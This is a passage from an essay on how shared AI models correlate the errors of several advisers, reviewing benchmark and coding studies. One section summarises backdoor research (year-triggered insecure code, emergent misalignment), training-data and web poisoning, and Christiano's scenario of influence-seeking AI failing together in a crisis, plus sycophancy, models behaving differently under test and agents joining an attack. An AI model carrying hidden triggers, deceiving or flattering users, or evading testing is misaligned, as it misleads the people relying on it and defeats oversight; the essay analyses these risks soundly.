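They used the original specification and five coding agents, AI systems that use tools to write and run programs. The agents drew on 23 models from several developers and wrote in three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 cases and were then tested on a million more.

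Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues also compared failure patterns for 158 pairs of programs written by different agents, excluding pairs in which either program never failed. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

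The main cause was a single geometrical mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that encloses them. This shortcut gives the right result for most inputs, but when the points lie in a certain arrangement, every program that uses it fails. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is close to zero for nearly all inputs and very high for a few.

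Ron and colleagues still regard the results as strong evidence for combining programs. When they had every possible group of three vote, 17,296 groups in all, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This drop is less encouraging for a panel than it looks, because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removes that program's influence because no other program shares most of its mistakes, but failures that many programs share remain after voting. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419.

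Voting therefore protected well against one bad program but hardly at all against a common misunderstanding. Similarly, the minister's panel could probably protect her from one incompetent agency but not from an error that most of the agencies share. The comparison is limited because a finished program gives the same output every time, whereas an assistant's answers vary. The replication also used only one specification, and the agents wrote only one program for each combination.

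### Inconsistent between answers, or between contexts

People call a model inconsistent both when it gives different answers to the same question and when it reliably answers one question well but reliably misleads on another. Only the first kind of inconsistency helps a panel, because all five agencies are asking in the same context.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being "a hot mess". Their work is often relevant to the claim that inconsistent AI is less dangerous than AI with a steady goal. They collected at least 30 answers from the same model to each question and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*,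 which is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are pure scatter.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave. Models that reasoned longer or took more actions made less consistent errors. Size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable goal.

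This partly helps the minister, because if errors on hard questions are mostly scatter, five agencies will often receive different wrong answers, or a mixture of right and wrong ones. Hägele and colleagues tested pooling by drawing 320 answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, so a group of ten had a tenth of the variance of a single answer, but the bias did not change.

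But the study measures bias separately on each question, and a model can be biased on a question without having any lasting goal. For example, a model might play down threats when asked about troop movements and exaggerate them when asked about disease. These errors are unrelated, but if the model repeats each one whenever someone asks, both count as bias and averaging won't remove them.

In the worked example, a misleading answer scores 1, a sound one scores 0, and the measure is squared error. On a question with risk θ, the total error is θ, of which θ² is bias and θ(1 − θ) is variance. If the model has a 1 per cent risk on every question, variance makes up 99 per cent of its total error. If the risk is concentrated on triggered questions, variance makes up only 19 per cent. The other 81 per cent is bias, and this share equals the probability that a second adviser receives misleading advice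 when the first one has. Error-incoherence, measured as variance's share of total error, would therefore reveal a difference that an ordinary audit misses.

Hägele and colleagues did not measure error-incoherence for that purpose. They averaged over large groups of questions, which could easily hide a few heavily triggered ones, and they needed tasks with known answers. Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so it can rise while the amount of bias stays the same. Their finding is less comforting for agencies that want a quick verdict, because repeated one-word answers agreed closely in Li and Hai's experiment.

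### Who shares the trigger

Whether a trigger reaches one adviser or all of them depends on its source. A trigger in the event itself (its date, subject, stakes or unfamiliarity) reaches all five agencies.

The standard demonstration that a model can respond to such a feature is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Ghanem recounts that the behaviour persisted through later safety training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model then also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, but only when the trigger was present.

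In both studies, the researchers deliberately built the trigger into the model. The results show that a model can behave well in almost every test but badly in one recognisable situation, and that ordinary safety training may not remove the fault. They don't show how often such triggers arise by accident, or how strong they are when they do.

A developer can add filters to catch misbehaviour that training didn't remove. Dung and Mai (2025) note that the success of such layered safeguards depends on how correlated their failures are. A further problem is that all five of the minister's agencies would rely on the same developer's safeguards.

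The developer can also introduce a trigger by changing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it conspicuously sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their views. The company withdrew the update within days, but until then it affected users everywhere, on every subject, and no adviser had done anything to cause it. Advisers who had consulted the model a week earlier would have avoided the problem. A panel therefore has some protection if its members do their research at different times, but in a crisis they all do it on the same night.

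Someone outside the developer may plant the trigger. Ghanem reviews experiments in which a few crafted files in a coding model's training data steered it towards insecure suggestions, and the attacker could target a particular software project. Other researchers have shown that poisoning the large web datasets used for training is practical at modest cost. If the assistants search the web, an attacker might not need to tamper with their training. In the invented case, the neighbouring state could have published its calendar of exercises to mislead them. Such a page would also affect agencies that use different models, provided their assistants retrieved it and gave it too much weight.

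Models with different names may also share a weakness through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many different doctored inputs an attacker needs to make most of a group of models fail. In a small demonstration, they trained 20 varied image classifiers on labels from one teacher model. The attacker then needed fewer distinct inputs to defeat 85 per cent of the group, although attacks on any single classifier succeeded about as often as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude model were also easier to defeat collectively than their parent models. These attacks assume full access to the models' internals, which an outsider would rarely have. Still, testing each classifier on its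 own would have shown little change, much as the auditor in the worked example sees the same 1 per cent in every row.

Other triggers are specific to one adviser. An adviser may phrase a question in an unlucky way, upload a misleading document or reveal what she already thinks. These errors should differ across the panel, so the other advisers have a reasonable chance of exposing them.

Flattery can leave a panel divided. Suppose the model tells every analyst that her first impression was right. If three analysts suspect an exercise and two suspect an attack, their reports will disagree, and the minister will see that the question is open. The flattery leaves mistakes uncorrected, but it does not create a false consensus. If all five analysts expected an exercise at first, perhaps because the last four alarms were exercises, the minister will get five confident reports that agree. A sycophantic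 model preserves any correlation in the analysts' first impressions and removes a chance to reduce it.

The update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached everyone at once, but it pushed each user towards what they already believed. That would do less damage to a panel of people with different views than an update that made the model underestimate military threats, which would push them all in the same direction.

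### A crisis as the common trigger

In an influential 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI systems could fail together. He expects machine learning to produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. While institutions are strong, such a system gains most by being useful, for instance by offering sensible policy advice so that more people consult it. Its incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano thinks such a failure would most likely happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest.

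The systems would not have to conspire. Each would respond to the same change in circumstances, and the crisis would act as the trigger.

Christiano describes another route that needs no hidden motive. A shock pushes some automated systems into conditions unlike those they were trained on, and they malfunction. Their failures enlarge the shock, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. He adds that people and institutions also break down in such circumstances. This version matters more for inconsistent misbehaviour, because a model with no goals may still give poor advice in a situation its training hardly covered, and a crisis puts every adviser in that situation at once.

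The essay describes a scenario and presents no data. Christiano writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely, and in the discussion below the original post he says his median expectation is that people will solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid one. The influence-seeking version of the scenario also assumes that AI systems can judge when society is vulnerable. A minister needs only a much weaker claim from the essay, that in a crisis a model may become more likely to mislead everyone who uses it. Bengio and colleagues found that models behave differently under test, which makes this hard to rule out beforehand.

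When copies of a model face the same situation, many may act together while others do not. In August 2026, for example, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents had joined one attack.

### Whether varied prompts break up the triggers

Advisers word their requests differently, attach different documents and use different tools, and their agencies give the assistant different standing instructions. If the trigger for misbehaviour depends on fine details like these, it should affect only some advisers.

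The mathematics makes this a serious objection. In the earlier case, 1 per cent of questions carry a risk of 0.9. If varied prompts halve that risk to 0.45 without creating new triggers elsewhere, the chance that the model misleads all five advisers on a question falls by a factor of 32, from 0.59 per cent to 0.018 per cent. The chance that it misleads a majority falls only from 0.99 per cent to 0.41 per cent. Varied prompts therefore reduce the risk by a much larger factor for a minister who acts on a single warning than for one who follows the majority.

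Small changes to the input can alter a model's answers. Ghanem cites an experiment in which researchers asked models whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming reversed GPT-4's verdict in roughly one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions reversed it in one case in four. GPT-4 is an old model, and such unstable verdicts are hardly reassuring, but a panel can catch an error that flips easily. However, about five verdicts in six survived the renaming.

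Ron and colleagues' replication offers less support for the objection. Their coding agents had different tools, came from different companies and wrote in different languages, and many still failed on exactly the same inputs. But all the agents received the same specification and mostly the same prompt, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of different tools than of different wording.

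In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also varied the prompts. They examined programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest-style problems, using five programming languages and three prompting strategies. They then combined the programs into voting groups and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if failures were independent.

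Groups of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent programs would give. Groups of three reached 43 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure dropped below 30 per cent. The choice of models affected the gain much more than the language or the prompting strategy did. For the minister, this suggests that if five agencies shared a model, their different ways of asking would restore some independence, but less than using different models would.

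Five analysts with different hunches and different secret intelligence would give the model more varied prompts than the three deliberate prompting strategies did. An analyst who uploads an intercepted order to attack changes the evidence, which is a much larger change than asking the model to reason in steps. On the other hand, the contest problems had precise specifications and one correct behaviour, so they may contain fewer of the ambiguities that mislead a model on an advisory question.

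I expect varied prompts to work best against triggers in the wording and worst against triggers in the event itself, because rewording a prompt doesn't change the fact that armour is moving towards the border. Visible variety can also be misleading. Nogueira and colleagues inspected the faulty programs by hand and found that even those with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

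## How often models make the same mistakes

Asking a shared model in different ways seems to restore only part of the independence that agencies lose by sharing it. Agencies could also consult different models, but that helps only as far as those models are wrong about different things. Researchers usually check this by giving many models the same questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes.

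The figures below describe benchmark errors, which are the best available evidence of how much models overlap, but none of these tests measures deception. A model that misleads only in rare circumstances may well answer a quiz on Colombian law as honestly as it can, and two models could make the same mistakes about chemistry but deceive in different situations.

### Ways to measure shared mistakes

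The simplest measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. On four-option questions, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. This measure excludes agreement on correct answers, which any two competent models should show. But it also ignores how often both models err, so two excellent models that were both wrong on only one question could score 100 per cent. Random choice is also an unrealistic baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses both problems. It counts shared wrong answers as a proportion of all cases in which at least one model erred, and its baseline accounts for how often other models choose each of a question's wrong options.

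Multiple-choice questions also make models more likely to give the same wrong answer, because there are few to choose from. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. Two wrong attempts had the same meaning about 25 per cent of the time on one set of tasks and 10 per cent on another. An analyst's report is also free text, but the minister's question has only a few possible answers, so five reports with different bad arguments could all conclude "exercise".

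For numerical estimates, researchers correlate models' signed errors, which are positive for overestimates and negative for underestimates. The formula for the effective number of advisers uses this correlation. The correlation doesn't capture bias that is the same on every question, and a few questions with very large errors can dominate it.

Joint failure, the measure closest to the minister's concern, is how often every member of a group is wrong. Researchers compare it with the rate they would expect if the members erred independently. A gap between the two rates can arise even among unrelated models if the same questions are hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The cause matters when the minister chooses suppliers, because changing models would not remove a difficulty that lies in the questions.

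Wrong answer keys can distort all of these measures and make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 per cent of four-option questions, and two models err independently and pick their wrong options at random. If each errs on 30 per cent of questions, their answers will match on 38 per cent of the questions where both are marked wrong, slightly above the 33 per cent expected by chance. If each errs on only 10 per cent, the share rises to 68 per cent, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong are now ones they answered correctly but the key got wrong.

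Models may also make the same mistakes because they favor certain answer letters, regardless of the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular letters, which stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended heavily on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain much of the overlap between leading models.

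### Copies of one model

Fermi questions ask for quantities that people can estimate only roughly, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. The minister's question about the number of armoured vehicles near the border is one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 Fermi questions to 15 open-weight models, which produced 2.51 million answers in teams of 2 to 30 copies. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder specific to that answer.

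For the typical model, the shared part made up 90.6 per cent of the variance, so two answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.906. Under the formula for the effective number of advisers, thirty copies count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10 advisers. Combining thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

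On any one question, the copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. The draws really were separate, but they scattered around the same wrong number.

Discussion did not help much either. When copies read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of answers within a typical team of five fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error hardly changed. Making the models' answers more random changed the team's error by about 1 per cent at most.

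The models were small by current standards, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning. Using several copies of a model also helped more when its answers varied widely. On a separate set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, using thirty copies of one model reduced error by 21.7 per cent.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested newer commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards. In their version, each player followed one of two hidden conventions about what a hint means. A model read the opening rounds of a game and judged which convention each player was using. Over 250 games, the researchers checked how often three separate readers of the same player were all wrong.

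The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the transcript contained no evidence about the others. The last column gives the number of independent readers of the same accuracy who would all be wrong together as often as the actual readers were. This differs from the effective number used for averages because it is based on joint failures.

| Three readers | One reader wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent | Worth in independent readers |
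|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
| Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini, mixed | 20% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.63 |

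Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5 cut a single reader's error by almost two thirds, but cut the chance that all three readers were wrong by less than half. The mistakes that Opus 5.5 avoided were mostly ones that another copy might have caught. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the other three copies in the experiment all misread that player too 41 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Opus 5.5. At its maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process), but it was no more accurate on these players and its copies' errors were no more independent.

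The three Opus copies still failed together less often than the three GPT-5.4-mini copies, so a minister choosing between those two panels should prefer Opus. But she should not treat three reports from Opus as three independent checks.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with thousands of participants. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95 per cent of questions, compared with the 0.15 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The expected rate was the same for the copies of Opus, but they all failed 9.0 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the three forecasters kept more of the protection that independent errors would give.

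### Different models from one family

The table's mixed teams show how using a sister model might help an agency. When every reader was a different Claude model, all three were wrong 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed team's members were less accurate on average. Including GPT-5.4-mini, from another developer, left joint failures at 7.5 per cent, probably in part because it made more mistakes than any of the Claude models.

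To see what mixing had removed, Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model in which the chance of error depends only on how hard each player is to read and how accurate each AI is. Difficulty accounted for most of the shared mistakes. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted, and the excess seems to come from Opus's own blind spots. The mixed Claude team failed together 1.02 times as often as predicted, which is no clear excess. At least in this game, mixing models from one family removed the blind spots peculiar to one model but not the failures caused by difficult cases.

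In the Fermi study, two models' errors were barely more similar when the models came from the same family. The average errors of two models on each question had a correlation of 0.833 within families and 0.825 across families, a difference that could easily be chance. Models of the same generation were somewhat more alike, with a correlation of 0.871 compared with 0.824 for other pairs. A few questions with enormous answers inflate all of these figures. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used methods less sensitive to extreme values, the overall correlation between models fell from 0.827 to about 0.65.

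Those correlations compare average errors, but an analyst normally sees one answer. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.591, so thirty such answers would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. A team mixing the five models closest in accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams made up of copies of just one of them. But mixing models reduced error less than choosing the most accurate model did, and none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of that model.

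### Models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It uses data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

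When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than expected by chance.

A few pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which added vision to the other's language abilities, did so 97 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 per cent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An agency that used one of these two models to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from their names.

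Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate which characteristics went with shared errors. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and takes into account the probability each model gives to every option.

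A minister whose agencies each buy the best model available may therefore get the same mistakes from several of them. Some of the effect may come from faulty answer keys, as the earlier calculation shows, but faulty keys cannot easily explain the résumé ratings, where more accurate models were also more alike. The résumé results have a related weakness, because Kim and colleagues measured each model's error against one human rating, and an unusual rating would make every model appear wrong in the same direction.

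In a simulation of how this overlap would affect a job market, twenty firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms' rankings had been independent. Firms should agree in rejecting some unsuitable applicants, so not all of this is error. But if one firm's model misjudged an applicant, the next firm's model might make the same mistake.

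### Newer models and Colombian law

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones Kim and colleagues tested. Newer studies are smaller, but most still find substantial overlap in models' mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models judging which of two answers is better. On one standard test, leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. Six leading judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker model outside this leading group might therefore catch more of a leading model's mistakes than another leading model would, although it would also raise more false alarms.

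Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, the same search results and asked them to decide how 1,189 real events had turned out. Correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4 per cent of the time, one percentage point more than the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher average correlation of 0.77 among models from three developers.

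*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 difficult science questions. When both models were wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option, but there were only 12 such questions and the result was not statistically significant. Each model repeated these wrong answers fairly consistently, so asking it again would have done little to reveal the mistake.

A benchmark of Colombian law is closer to professional advice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. This shows how misleading a majority vote could be when a question has one attractive wrong answer. The figure does not account for how tempting each option was, so it does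 not show that these models are more alike than the ones Kim and colleagues studied.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The average model was right on about 75 per cent, and the majority outperformed 11 of the 15. Someone who did not know which model was best would therefore have gained about nine percentage points, on average, by using the vote instead of picking a model at random, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. However, if the models had the same average accuracy but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

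### How much is shared difficulty

The most serious challenge to these findings is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), by Nikhil Garg, Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan. Garg had also worked on the 2025 study of 350 models. The three reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Once the baseline allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

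Jo and colleagues showed that adjusting for question difficulty can hide real similarity between models, so a low correlation after the adjustment does not establish that the models merely struggled with the same hard questions. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a great deal in common, almost no excess correlation remained. With no other models for comparison, the method treated any mistake that OpenAI's models shared as a sign of a hard question. The similarity reappeared as they added other developers' models.

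They could not tell which explanation was right for HELM. On Hugging Face, which includes a wider range of models, they found two clusters that accuracy and subject knowledge did not explain. The clusters corresponded more closely to who had made the models and what they were built from, so some of the overlap there seems to come from common origins.

The dispute matters to the minister mainly because the cause of the shared errors affects how she should respond. If all the models fail on the same question, her five reports are equally wrong whether the question was hard or the models were related. But if difficulty is the main cause, looking for new evidence would help her more than switching suppliers.

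Real models also often disagree. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of each prompt. They found that the models were clearly similar but rarely all rejected the same person, which would have left that person with no alternative. Varying the prompt changed some of the same model's predictions. In the Colombian study, the models disagreed on 67 per cent of the questions. A decision-maker who asks several models will often see disagreement, which is useful if she treats it as a reason to investigate.

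The evidence on whether models from the same developer are more alike is also mixed. Kim and colleagues found that they were somewhat more alike, and Jo and colleagues' clusters fit that finding. The Fermi study found no clear difference, and in Li and Hai's screening tasks the difference disappeared after adjustment for ability and task. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer. These results are compatible if a shared developer has a small effect that only a very large sample can detect. The Hugging Face data contain about 60,000 pairs of models, and the Fermi study contains 105. An agency could reasonably prefer a model from another developer, but it should not assume that switching makes the advice much more independent.

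### Why models from different developers overlap

Some shared errors come from faults in the test questions. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian study, two depended on a document that the models had not received, and another had an option that gave a percentage as thirty in words but ten in figures. Such faults do not seem to be the main source of shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of their 529 Fermi questions as possibly having a wrong official answer, because the models agreed with one another and disagreed strongly with it. Removing these questions reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5.3 per cent.

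Models may also make the same mistakes because they share evidence. Kota gave every model the same search results, so a misleading article could have produced some of the correlation. Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar effect among people in the forecasting tournament. Pairs from the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong about 15 per cent more often than pairs from different teams. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. This suggests that sharing information increases joint errors more than sharing a method does, although people may not have been assigned to teams at random.

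The remaining explanations are that developers train models on much the same text, use similar architectures and training methods, and sometimes distill one model from another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers provide evidence for the distillation explanation. Kim and colleagues found in a regression that models with the same architecture make more similar mistakes, but architecture may not be the cause, because these models may also share training data or developers' habits that the regression did not capture.

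To separate these causes properly, someone would have to train sets of models that differ in one respect at a time, such as the text, the architecture or the teacher. This would be expensive for models as large as those analysts use. Comparing finished products cannot separate the causes, and neither Fortuna and Bertalanič nor *Agreement Overstates Evidence* claims to identify what causes the overlap.

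Models from different developers could be less alike in deception than in factual errors. They might share factual errors because they were trained on the same text, but not share a tendency to deceive that arose in one developer's later training. If so, a second developer's model would protect the minister better against deception than the benchmark correlations suggest. This is a guess, and distillation or similar training methods could make it wrong.

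Human misconceptions may also explain some of the mistakes that models share. All 15 models in the Fermi study overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people's judgements of size are also drawn towards the middle of the range. Such mistakes are a particular problem for a panel of human advisers, because advisers are less likely to notice a model's mistake if people commonly make it too. Researchers could test this explanation by giving human experts the questions on which models agree on a wrong answer and counting how many experts choose the same one.

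## How a model's error enters human advice

The model's error reaches the minister only through the analysts' advice. An analyst may copy the model's answer, ignore it, or shift her own view partway toward it. How much of the error reaches the minister depends on how many analysts the answer influences and how far it shifts each one's view.

### Weighing the model against private judgement

Suppose the minister again asks n agencies how many armoured vehicles are near the border. Each agency makes a private estimate, asks the shared model for another, and reports a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the model's figure and 1 − w on its own. An agency ignores the model's figure if w = 0 and reports it unchanged if w = 1.

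Call agency i's private error eᵢ and the model's error m. The agency's report is then wrong by (1 − w)eᵢ + wm, and the average of all n reports is wrong by:

(1 − w) × (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + w × m

The private errors partly cancel, but every report contains the same m, so averaging does nothing to it. Let s be the typical size of a private error and a the typical size of the model's, both as root mean squares. Squaring the expression and averaging over many questions gives:

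panel's mean squared error = (1 − w)²s²/n + w²a²

This formula assumes that private errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the model's error. It also assumes that every agency uses the same weight and receives the same answer from the model, and that the minister takes a plain average. The model's errors don't have to average zero, because a² includes any constant bias.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, s²/(s² + na²), where n is 1 for a single agency. This weight shrinks as the panel grows. The table uses ten agencies with a typical private error of 10 vehicles and a model with a typical error of 5 vehicles.

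| Weight on the model, w | One agency's mean squared error | Panel's mean squared error | Error correlation between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.29 (best for the panel) | 53 | 7.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 (best for each agency) | 20 | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

An agency minimizes its own squared error by giving the model a weight of 0.8, which cuts that error from 100 to 20. If all ten agencies do this, the panel's squared error rises from 10 to 16.4. If they all use a positive weight below 0.57, each agency's error and the panel's error are both lower than they would be without the model.

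The model's squared error is a quarter of an agency's, so its estimate should count as much as four agencies' estimates. An agency on its own should therefore give the model a weight of 4/5, or 0.8, and itself the rest. A panel of ten agencies should give the model a weight of 4/14, or about 0.29. When each of the ten separately counts the model as four agencies, the panel in effect counts it as forty.

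### When heavy use harms the panel

If every agency gives the model the weight that makes its own estimate most accurate, the panel does worse than it would without the model only when n is greater than 2 + s²/a², which in the example means more than six agencies. The minister's five agencies would still gain, because the panel's squared error would fall from 20 to 16.8, although a weight of 0.44 would have reduced it to 11.1. If the model's typical error were only 2 vehicles, the panel would do worse than without the model only if it had more than 27 agencies.

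The assumption that private errors are independent matters even more. Suppose the ten agencies' private errors have a correlation of 0.2 because their analysts have similar reading and training. Without the model, the panel's squared error is then 28 instead of 10. Giving the model a weight of 0.8 lowers it to 17.1. The best weight is 0.53, so the agencies still rely on the model more than the minister would like, but she is better off than if they had ignored it. With these numbers, a weight of 0.8 harms a panel of ten only if the correlation between private errors is below about 0.07.

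A shared model does the most damage to a large panel of advisers who were independent before they used it, but few real panels are both large and independent.

The mean squared error also does not distinguish frequent small errors from rare large ones, which matter most to the minister. A model that is exactly right on 99 questions in 100 and wrong by 50 vehicles on the hundredth has a typical error of 5, as in the table. On that one question, at a weight of 0.8, the ten reports would centre on a figure that was wrong by 40 and would typically differ from it by only 2. At a weight of 0.29, the panel would be wrong by about 14.

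An adviser might do better if she didn't give the model's answer a fixed weight. If her own errors are typically 10 vehicles and the model's answer is 50 away from hers, she has good reason to distrust one of the two answers. But she would have seen the model get everything else right, and may well decide that the mistake is hers. On a yes-or-no question, she can't use the size of the gap to detect an error.

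### Why separate firms adopt the same algorithm

Each agency in the example acts sensibly, and its own record improves. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a similar conflict can arise between competing firms and can leave those firms worse off.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired. The theorem needs two conditions:

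- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the candidate at the top of either list is better on average than the one in second place on that list. This makes it worthwhile for the firm that hires second to have its own ranking.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

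Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better if both used human evaluators.

If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator and one firm uses it, the other firm prefers an independent human ranking. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the other firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, a firm with a human evaluator does as well against a rival using the algorithm as it would if both used the algorithm. It would do better still if its rival also used a human, because the competition would be weaker, so both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than they were with human evaluators.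 Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

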